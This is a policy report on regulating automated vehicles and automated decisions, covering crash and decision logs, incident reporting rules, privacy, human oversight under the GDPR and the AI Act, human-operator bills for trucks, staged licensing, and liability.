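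For buses and lorries, the argument continued into May 2026, a month before the vote. The drafts relied on the triggers in the existing rules for heavy-vehicle recorders. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA object that three of these triggers (the vehicle's last stop, activation of a safety system and sudden deceleration) are unreliable signs of a crash. They add that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to store the data for several months. They want to use a detected collision together with either the airbag system, where there is one, or a new independent trigger.

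The industry's concern about storage is reasonable, since a city bus brakes sharply quite often and each recording takes up space. But its objection assumes that the purpose is to record crashes. An auditor checking whether a new software version has made a fleet of buses brake harder needs the recordings in which nobody was hurt. A short entry for every hard braking, with detailed data only for collisions, would serve both purposes reasonably well. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN forum changed the data recording specifications further before it adopted the final text in June.

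### A car hits a cyclist

Suppose a level 4 taxi is driving through a European city at dusk, at 40 km/h. A cyclist in plain view crosses from the right at 15 km/h. The car detects the cyclist in good time but predicts that they will stop at the kerb, so it brakes too late and hits them. The next day, an investigator who does not know about the mistaken prediction reads the log and finds the following entries, each with the date, position and software version.

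| Time | Entry | What the investigator can tell | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:02:40 | ADS activated | The software was driving, since no deactivation follows | Whether it should have been driving in that light |
| 17:41:07 | Emergency manoeuvre starts; reason: collision risk | The car recognised a danger before the impact | When it first detected the cyclist, and what it expected them to do |
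| 17:41:08 | Collision detected | The car hit something at this junction | What it hit, and at what speed |
| 17:41:08 | Controlled stop begins | The car responded to the collision | How hard it had been braking before |
| 17:41:10 | Car safely at rest | It stopped within three seconds of the impact | How far it travelled after the impact |
| 17:41:10 | Emergency manoeuvre ends | The ADS regarded the emergency as over | Whether the cyclist was clear of the car |
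| 17:41:16 | Request to remote operator | The car asked for help within seven seconds of stopping | What the operator could see |

There is no entry for a crash-recorder trigger, because the cyclist was too light to cause one. The investigator therefore has no speed data.

The log shows whether a person or the automated driving system (ADS) was driving. TRL notes that if the ADS was in control, the log can establish that the manufacturer is legally liable rather than the person in the car. In Britain, liability would fall on the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how the vehicle drives.

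The log gives much less information about the braking. Its timestamps are in whole seconds, so the entries at 17:41:07 and 17:41:08 could be almost two seconds apart or almost simultaneous, even if the clock was perfectly accurate. Under the braking values that the European rules assume, a car that began to brake two seconds before the impact would have slowed from 40 km/h to about 2 km/h. If it began a tenth of a second before, it would have hit the cyclist at full speed. The investigator knows that braking came first but cannot tell from the log how fast the car was going when it hit the cyclist.

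The log also can't show whether the car met the performance standard. The European Commission's standard for pedestrians also covers cyclists, so the car must avoid hitting a cyclist who crosses in plain view at 15 km/h or less, but only has to slow down if the cyclist was hidden. To apply this rule, the investigator needs three facts that the log doesn't contain: whether the cyclist was visible, how fast they were riding and, if they were hidden, how fast the car was going when it hit them.

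The UN recording would answer several of these questions. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 78 metres in seven seconds, so the images should show the cyclist approaching in plain view. The record of detected objects might show that the software had registered the cyclist well before it braked. If so, the investigator could rule out a blocked view or a sensor failure and conclude that the system detected the cyclist but did not brake straight away.

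The vehicle's records alone can't show why it carried on. To find out, the maker would have to run the same software version on the recorded data, examine what the software predicted and look for similar cases in its training and tests. Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands, and may not produce a list of objects to record. In March 2025, the European Commission submitted a proposal on recording data from these "end-to-end" systems.

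### Who has to report, and when

The European Commission requires makers to report on three timescales. They must notify the authorities "without delay" of a critical occurrence, which is a collision that happens while the ADS is engaged and in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or the physical damage exceeds "a certain threshold" that the definition does not specify. They have one month to report listed problems that they need to fix, such as driving outside the operating conditions or failing to reach a safe stop when one was necessary. These two kinds of report go to the approval authorities, the Commission and the market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale.

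Every year, makers also report to the authority that approved the vehicle. They must show that the ADS performs consistently with its pre-sale assessment, that it still meets the requirements and that they have dealt with any significant new safety problem. The figures are totals per hour of operation or per kilometre. If a fleet's emergency stops became rarer overall but began to cluster at one crossing, the yearly rate would improve without showing the cluster. The authorities can ask for the underlying data, but someone has to suspect a problem first. Makers should tell the approval authority if they processed the data before providing it.

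The UN rules follow broadly the same pattern of prompt, 30-day and annual reports. Connected Automated Driving's article *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says makers must report "critical and significant occurrences" so that regulators learn from vehicles in use.

In the United States, NHTSA has collected crash reports from makers and operators since 2021 under its Standing General Order, without having approved the vehicles first. The Department of Transportation's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2021) shows that the reporting covered level 2 driver assistance as well as ADS from its first year. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it covers crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact.

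NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. They report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report a crash involving a level 2 car just because a vehicle was towed away.

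The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office, which reviews federal demands for information. In March 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that it would seek to extend the current approval, with modifications. By May, in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it was asking for a three-year "reinstatement" instead, which suggests the approval had lapsed in between. The agency said the changes would reduce the burden on companies and focus the reporting more on safety-critical information. It had received fourteen comments on the first notice and accepted more until 25 June.

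The American and European rules can treat the same collision differently. If the cyclist in the example had only a few bruises, needed no medical help and left only a scratch on the car, the collision would probably not be a critical occurrence in Europe. In the United States, the company would have to report it within five days because the car had struck a cyclist. The American rule is better for learning about such cases, since the same software fault might kill a cyclist if the car were travelling a few kilometres per hour faster.

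### Privacy

A log that helps to explain a crash can also reveal where people go. This is a greater concern for a privately owned car than for a taxi. The European log records the date, time and position whenever the ADS switches on or off. If the owner uses the ADS for whole journeys, the entries show where each trip began and ended, possibly for six months. The place where the car starts every morning usually identifies its owner, even if the log contains no name.

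Lawmakers dealt with this problem by keeping sensitive data out of the crash recorder. The UN rules, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, exclude the vehicle identification number, the vehicle's position, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. A 2026 amendment for vehicles that an ADS can drive keeps these exclusions and extends the exclusion of driver information to "any user", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026). Similarly, when someone reads out decision-log entries together with crash-recorder data, the European rules replace the date and time with the number of seconds before the trigger and remove anything that would identify the vehicle, its user or its owner.

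Omitting dates and positions works for research into how crashes happen, but a log without them could not be used to establish who was driving when a particular cyclist was hit. The full decision log therefore keeps both. To protect the owner, it records occurrences instead of a continuous track and overwrites old entries, while European and national law govern access. How well this protects the owner depends on who may demand the log in a given country, and for what purpose. An insurer investigating one collision, for example, needs only a few minutes of the six months of entries.

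Images recorded under the UN rules affect people who never chose to ride in the car, including pedestrians. Limiting the recording to 14 seconds around a triggering event is a sensible response if such events are rare. If every instance of sharp braking triggered a recording, a fleet would store images of many strangers to whom nothing had happened.

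## The case for a person behind each consequential decision

Regulators and investigators use a machine's records mainly to correct what it does next. That is little help to someone whose loan application a machine has already rejected. People who favour human supervision start from the applicant's position and argue that a person must answer for a decision that changes someone's life, and that whoever is affected deserves reasons and a hearing. They add that people may notice things the tests weren't designed to catch, and that machines shouldn't make some decisions at all.

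### Why it should be a person

Nobody can blame or punish a machine, so if no person made a decision, whoever it harmed may have nobody to hold to account. Software makes it easier to divide responsibility among many people. One firm calculates a score, another buys it, a clerk reads it off a screen, and each can blame the next. Requiring a particular person to decide prevents this, provided that the person could have decided otherwise and isn't just there to take the blame. A company can also answer for its machines, as British law requires for self-driving vehicles, but it does so after the harm. Supporters of supervision want a person to consider the decision before it takes effect.

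The argument for giving people reasons and a hearing is partly about accuracy. A loan applicant may have repaid the debt that counts against her, or may share a name with someone who defaulted. She can point this out only if she knows why the lender refused her and can reach someone with the power to change the decision. The argument is also about dignity, because a lender that explains its decision and listens to her treats her as someone who can argue back. An accurate score doesn't meet this demand, because even one that is right about 95 applicants in 100 gives the other five no way to show that it is wrong about them.

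People in safety work have long hoped that human supervisors will notice the unexpected. In *Testimony of Cole Scandaglia* (2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Scandaglia of the Teamsters union says that automated track inspection equipment on American railways sometimes measures the position of the rails more precisely than people can, but identifies only six of the 23 types of defect that inspectors must look for. It misses worn rails, vegetation and obstructions, for example. This is good evidence for keeping track inspectors, but it doesn't show that people will notice the unexpected, because all 23 types are already on a list. How often supervisors notice unlisted problems is an empirical question.

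Some people would keep certain decisions from machines even if the machines never made mistakes. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. "Oversight" could mean several roles, but for a prison sentence or a missile strike it most naturally means an approver, since a reviewer would come too late. How his principle applies to driving is less clear, because almost any manoeuvre could kill someone but hardly any is a decision about whether someone should live.

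### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), puts several of these arguments into practice. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, notes that the EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

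Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, sets out three exceptions. A firm may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Because the prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a firm could try to escape it by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that an applicant would repay a loan, and a bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score. As the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*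 points out, a bank employee had made the final decision, so there was human intervention.

The court nevertheless held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Otherwise the agency would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court sent the case back to the German judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

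The ruling makes it harder to satisfy Article 22 with a person who merely passes on a score, but it sets no threshold for how strongly a decision must draw on that score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score probably draws strongly on it, but one that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview may not.

A later ruling, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerned the right to reasons. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might satisfy this requirement, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a firm says the explanation would reveal a trade secret,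 it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

Under Article 22, someone with real influence over the decision must approve it or, where an exception applies, someone must reconsider it on request. Unlike an auditor, a bank employee who hears a complaint can still change the decision.

### What the AI Act asks for

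The EU's AI Act is often said to require a "human in the loop". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is more modest. It tells the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

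- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state

This list describes a person who monitors the system and can intervene. It doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A bank could let a system decide thousands of loan applications and still comply, as long as its staff could follow what the system was doing, reverse its decisions and switch it off. The GDPR might still forbid the arrangement.

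Article 14 does require at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

*EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, emphasises that Article 14 concerns design. The system has to make it possible for a human to check the output, so a company can't comply just by writing a procedure that says someone will. The Act separately addresses the risk that nobody uses well-designed controls, by requiring the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

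Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act requires both logs and human oversight, so neither can substitute for the other.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Article 14 does not apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle rules, whose drafters must take the Act's requirements into account.

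Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has called for something close to Article 14's stop button. In October 2026 he argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). This too requires someone to watch the model, and it protects the company that runs the model more directly than the people the model makes decisions about.

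### Human operators in driverless trucks

American trade unions are campaigning hard for human supervision of vehicles. The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million people in North America, want a human operator with a commercial driving licence in every driverless vehicle, as Axios reported in *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025).

Colorado's legislature passed a bill of this kind in May 2026, by 59 votes to 4 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) would have required a licensed person to ride in the truck, monitor its driving and intervene to prevent anything illegal or unsafe. Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each offence, reaching $512,000 for the tenth. The rule would have expired in 2031, after the state patrol had reported on its effects.

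Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 28 May, after vetoing a similar one in 2025. He wrote that the new bill risked keeping Coloradans from innovation that would improve safety. His office had offered to accept a requirement limited to cases such as school buses, oversized vehicles and hazardous cargo, but the offer was rejected, according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026).

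California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required human operators in heavy driverless vehicles. In his second veto message, which the California Air Resources Board (CARB) reproduces in *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of these vehicles and that only California actively prohibited it. The state lifted the prohibition in April 2026. By August it had given test permits to companies including Aurora and Kodiak, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

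The union sued that month. Teamsters California (2026) argues that the state's motor vehicle department avoided a required economic study by using a procedure meant for minor changes, and that the department claimed the trucks would not eliminate a single job. It also says the department failed to consider the danger to other motorists. The union wants the court to repeal the rules, but a victory on procedure would not establish that trucks need a person on board. Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, promised to reverse the rules if elected.

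Several other states have considered similar requirements. Alaska's House passed a bill in spring 2026, and its sponsor cited the state's changeable weather and roads, according to Lehman's *Alaska House advances bill regulating autonomous vehicles*. The bill was in Senate committees by mid-May. A Massachusetts bill would require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle, including cars, according to the Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025). The unions have had more success stopping bills that the industry wants, and blocked them in at least eight states in early 2026, according to Williams's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

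In May 2026, a US House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). The bill, which was then awaiting a vote of the full House, would require a human operator on board only when the vehicle carries minors or hazardous materials (CCJ, *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*). Senator Josh Hawley had drafted a stricter bill that would require a "human safety operator" behind the wheel at all times (Reason, 2025).

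The unions are concerned about safety and jobs, and they distrust the companies. Scandaglia told the Senate that the main motive for driverless vehicles is to eliminate labour costs, and that driving is the most common occupation for American men without a college degree. He dismissed self-certification as box-checking and, for railways, opposed performance-based rules that would let companies judge their own safety from "in-house metrics, data, and reporting". That objection applies to any indirect regulation in which the company supplies most of the evidence, though independent audits would partly address it.

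The industry replies that a human operator would defeat the purpose of a driverless truck. In a letter against the Colorado bill, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) called the requirement an effective ban and said no state authorising driverless vehicles had such a requirement. It cited a shortage of 78,000 drivers and argued that automated vehicles don't drink, text or fall asleep. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told Axios that trucking is a dangerous and unhealthy job and that drivers could move into dispatch and terminal work. Brian Norman of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that rules should depend on "performance, not headcount" in a Washington Examiner article, *Embracing the future* (2026).

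Both sides' safety arguments have a gap. The industry compares automated trucks with human drivers, but the bills would let the software drive and add a person to watch it, so the relevant comparison is between an automated truck with an observer and the same truck without one. The unions' own evidence from the railways suggests that people who monitor automation can be poorly prepared to take over. Scandaglia said that some railways require engineers to use an automatic control system for as much as 95 per cent of a trip, and that engineers then have to take back control in difficult situations with almost no warning. He feared that they would lose their skills and proposed minimum periods of manual driving. An observer in a self-driving truck would have the same problem, and the Colorado bill required the observer only to monitor and intervene.

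Requiring a person on board may still make sense for a limited period or for dangerous cargo, where one prevented crash could justify the wages. Colorado's expiry date would have forced lawmakers to look at the evidence again. The most useful evidence would have been a record of how often observers intervened and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

### Loans and steering

The case for involving a person is much stronger for a loan than for a steering movement. A lender makes one decision about a named applicant, usually has at least a few hours to make it, and can reverse a refusal. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a day. If employees spent 15 minutes on each, the bank would need about 31 people working eight-hour days. If it automated the decisions and 50 applicants a day asked for a half-hour hearing, it would need about three people to hold the hearings.

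A car's steering software constantly makes small corrections, most of which don't matter on their own. When one contributes to a collision, a particular person is harmed, but the software wasn't deciding about that person the way a bank decides about a loan applicant. The victim could not have objected beforehand, and a hearing afterwards can't undo the injury. The victim still deserves an explanation and someone to answer for what happened, and both are possible without a person supervising each correction.

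Whether a person can usefully supervise decisions depends on their pace rather than their stakes. A steering error can kill, but steering leaves no time for a person to review each decision. The Austrian customer lost only a €10 phone contract, and there was time for a person to reconsider it. Driverless fleets also require some decisions that are slow, few and consequential, such as whether to release a new software version, open a new district or keep the cars running in a snowstorm. A named person can make each of these decisions and answer for it. An AI agent that shops for someone makes both kinds of decision in a single task. It may compare hundreds of prices before it spends any money, and the obvious point to ask the user to confirm is before payment.

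## The cases for staged licensing and for liability

A company that runs driverless taxis has to decide when to enter a new district, remove the safety driver or start using motorways. Under staged licensing, it must get a regulator's permission for each step by providing evidence from the previous one. Under liability, the company decides alone and pays for any harm that results. Neither approach requires a person to approve each of the car's decisions. But supporters of both doubt that standards and audits are enough, because the right standard may be impossible to write or because outsiders know too little to check the company's work.

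### Why a fixed standard may not fit

London and Danks favour staged licensing because they doubt that anyone can write a performance standard for a machine that has to recognise its own context. To write one, a regulator would need to know whether every possible situation can be listed, which features identify each one, and whether the sensors can detect those features in all conditions. It would also need to know whether the same features identify the same situations in another city, or in the same city after pedestrians change their habits.

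Many American school zones, for example, have a lower speed limit only at certain times, so a car has to detect both where the zone is and whether it is active. In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began evaluating a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break the limit in active zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner's supporting evidence was three links to video footage. If the allegation is true, a test of speed control would not have revealed the fault, because a car can hold 20 mph and still fail to detect that 20 mph is the limit.

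A regulator could add a test with an active school zone, but only after someone had thought of it. London and Danks think their questions can be answered, but not all of them before the vehicle has driven on real roads, so they argue that approval has to come in steps.

### Trials for vehicles

London and Danks model their scheme on the way new drugs reach patients. In both cases, they argue, a new technology enters a complicated and changing environment before anyone knows exactly when or why it works. Under their scheme, the regulator would approve an "ensemble", which includes the vehicle's hardware and software and the assumptions about where it will drive and what it will meet there. Their example is a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads. If its owner uses the same truck and software to deliver to any address in the city, that is a different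 ensemble and needs new evidence.

Early-phase testing takes place in simulation and on closed sites. Developers vary the conditions to find out where the vehicle fails, and build a model that predicts when it will be reliable. The regulator sees this model, the hardware and the software before the vehicle goes on a public road.

In transitional testing, the vehicle drives on real roads under careful monitoring, first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones. The developer checks whether the vehicle recognises the situations included in the model and looks for any that are missing from it. London and Danks call a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative", since it doesn't show what the vehicle encountered. This phase ends when the developer believes the vehicle can operate independently in its intended area and the regulator agrees.

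Confirmatory testing then measures how reliable the vehicle is in uncontrolled conditions. Trained engineers supervise it at first, and the developer logs each intervention and traces its cause. London and Danks compare this phase to the years after a drug's approval, when doctors prescribe the drug and its maker watches for side effects. The regulator approves the vehicle only for contexts in which it has met the required benchmarks. The scheme therefore uses per-decision supervision only while the regulator is still learning what the vehicle can do.

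The regulator would resemble the US Food and Drug Administration. It could keep a vehicle off the market, demand data from every stage of development and order changes after approval. It would have to protect trade secrets, but it would see data from several competing firms and could pass on lessons they would not share with each other.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on updates. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but makers keep changing their driving software. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes. If a firm released an update every month and each review took three months, its fleet would always be running old software. The regulator would have to decide which updates are minor enough to skip review, as authorities must under the UN rules.

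### The cost of waiting

London and Danks accept that more testing and disclosure would probably slow development. They think the delay is justified, as it is for drugs, because buyers can't judge the product's safety for themselves and its failures can kill. But human drivers kill people too, so if licensing delays a safer machine by a year, people die who would have lived. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared policies across many simulated futures in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Allowing automated vehicles on the road when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

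Whether delaying a new fleet of autonomous vehicles saves lives depends on how safe the vehicles are. Suppose that human driving leads to 12 deaths per billion miles, roughly the American rate, and that the fleet would replace a billion miles of human driving next year. A year's delay would lead to six more deaths if the fleet's death rate is half the human one, but would prevent twelve if it is double. Nobody knows the fleet's death rate before the trials, so the possible deaths from delay are a reason to run the trials quickly, but not to skip them.

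Another drawback is that pedestrians near a test vehicle, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. London and Danks call this a legitimate ethical concern, but reply that developers have to do some of their learning on public roads under any system, and that a regulator with the power to stop the experiment protects the public better than one without it. They also acknowledge the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, and expect political resistance because the burden would fall on a small group of developers.

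### California's permits

California comes closest to this scheme. A manufacturer there needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy commercially. According to the California DMV's announcement of the state's current rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each of the two testing phases requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside technical help if necessary.

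The mileage requirement for light vehicles is modest. Twenty-five taxis that each drive 200 miles a day would complete a phase in ten days, and could cover much of that distance on the same quiet streets. The safety case therefore matters much more. Before it grants a deployment permit, the department must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define this term. London and Danks wanted the regulator to publish benchmarks for each context, which would give companies and the public a better idea of what the regulator will accept.

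California does follow them in treating a change of use as a reason for new evidence. A manufacturer needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the days its vehicles operate. To get it, the manufacturer may have to drive more test miles and submit more documents. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit to test without one. Some of the others may never have applied for a permit to test without a driver.

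A regulator can also narrow a permit. In November 2025 the department enlarged Waymo's territory, which had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, mainly, the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only in California, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

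The main practical advantage of a staged licence is that the department could withdraw permission for one type of road and leave the rest of the service running. But California's stages had not kept the cars out of construction zones, so a staged licence still needs good monitoring after approval.

### Zoox and the Cybercab

The US government does not license driverless cars, but it has staged the deployment of some of them through temporary, capped exemptions from safety standards. Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and it needed an exemption because the car lacks equipment that federal standards require. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) exempted it from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, brakes and rear visibility. The exemption lasts two years and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox also had to satisfy regulators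 in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides there.

None of the eight standards concerns how the car drives, but NHTSA has used a rule about equipment to supervise driving by attaching a condition. Under it, the agency issues "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, another law firm's analysis, interprets this as a way to widen a vehicle's permitted operations step by step.

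NHTSA can't impose similar conditions on Waymo's current cars, because they don't need such an exemption. The agency is also rewriting its equipment standards for cars without human drivers. After that, exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If the agency issues the new equipment rules before there is any federal standard for driving, it will have given up its means of staging deployment without replacing it.

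The exemption has also revived concerns about regulatory capture. Reason argued that Zoox has an incumbent's advantages as the only company with a commercial exemption, and that oversight designed to evolve with Zoox's technology is hardly neutral between companies. The concern is fair for any regulator that learns mainly from one firm.

Instead of asking for an exemption, Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets all applicable federal standards. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

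One of those standards requires a foot control to activate the brakes. Lambert (2026) writes in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't cover a car without one. A week after the launch, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla replied after an extension to 30 October but marked the entire response confidential, so the public can't read it.

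Zoox tried self-certification too, in 2022, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, but later withdrew its claims of compliance as a condition of an exemption for demonstration rides, which NHTSA granted in August 2025. Zoox now has a cap on its number of vehicles and needs authorisation to expand, whereas Tesla, with a similar car, went into service first and is answering questions afterwards. If Tesla wins its argument, other companies will have little reason to apply for exemptions. Even if it loses, the case will not settle whether a Cybercab recognises an active school zone, because the dispute is about pedals and mirrors.

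### Letting the firm decide and pay

Liability relies on the firm's own interest in avoiding harm. Suppose a better sensor would cost a robotaxi fleet $2 million a year and prevent crashes that cost their victims $3 million. A firm that has to pay for every crash will buy the sensor, even if no regulator knows about it. If only half the victims recover their losses, the sensor will save the firm just $1.5 million, and the firm probably won't buy it.

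In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell analysed when this incentive is enough. He compared liability with regulation on four factors: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that a robotaxi firm understands its own software far better than any official does, and can act on that knowledge the same day without waiting for a rule. The regulator's only advantage in knowledge is that it can see crashes from several firms and notice a danger that one of them has not met yet.

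Companies differ in their ability to pay damages. Waymo and Zoox have very rich parent companies, though a parent isn't automatically liable for its subsidiary's debts. A start-up may have little to lose, and a bad software update affects its whole fleet at once. If a firm with $50 million in assets releases an update that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 million. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50,000. It would not spend $100,000 to remove the fault, even though doing so would prevent $1 million of expected harm. California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, self-insurance or a surety bond. This helps up to the sum covered and gives an outside insurer a reason to ask about the software.

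Someone hit by a robotaxi usually knows which firm operates it, whereas someone made ill by polluted air may never learn which factory to sue. Proving that the robotaxi's software was at fault is much harder than identifying the firm.

Liability has a cost advantage if crashes are rare, because regulators cost money every year, whether or not anyone gets hurt, while courts do most of their work after an accident. But a trial about driving software needs expert witnesses, and no one will pay for them in a case over minor damage, such as a scraped bumper.

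Shavell concluded that a complete solution would use both liability and regulation, with the balance depending on the four conditions. For robotaxis, the main reasons to add regulation are that firms might be unable to pay damages and victims might be unable to prove fault. Lawmakers and scholars have been working on the problem of proof.

### The insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable to anyone injured, including the vehicle's user. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can pay less to a victim who was partly to blame. It can also limit its cover, or recover money, if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety.

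Once it has paid, the insurer can recover the money from whoever was responsible, possibly the maker. Someone still has to argue about the software, but an insurer can do that much more easily than a single victim. Five hundred claims for scraped bumpers at £2,000 each add up to £1 million, which is enough to justify hiring an expert. The insurer can also compare claims before and after an update and charge more for a fleet that is getting worse. A robotaxi company that builds, runs and insures its own cars bears the cost of crashes directly, so it keeps a strong incentive to prevent them, but no outside insurer examines its software.

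### A human driver's duty of care

Another way to help victims is to have the court judge the driving instead of the design. *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by the lawyer William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, proposes that American law recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one, and hold the manufacturer responsible when it breaches that duty. If a robotaxi ran a red light and hit someone, the court would treat this as negligence, as it would for a human driver, without needing to know how the software had classified the light. In an American claim over a defective design, by contrast, the victim often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which requires experts and access to the manufacturer's documents.

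The same comparison can work as a safety test before a vehicle goes on sale. In *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a consultation on British law, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered whether an ADS should have to avoid causing any "fault accident", meaning one for which a human driver would have been liable in negligence.

A human duty of care sets too low a standard for tasks that machines do better than people, such as braking quickly. If an automated driving system (ADS) failed to avoid a crash that only a machine could have avoided, it might still have driven as well as a careful person, and the victim would have to fall back on claiming that the product was defective.

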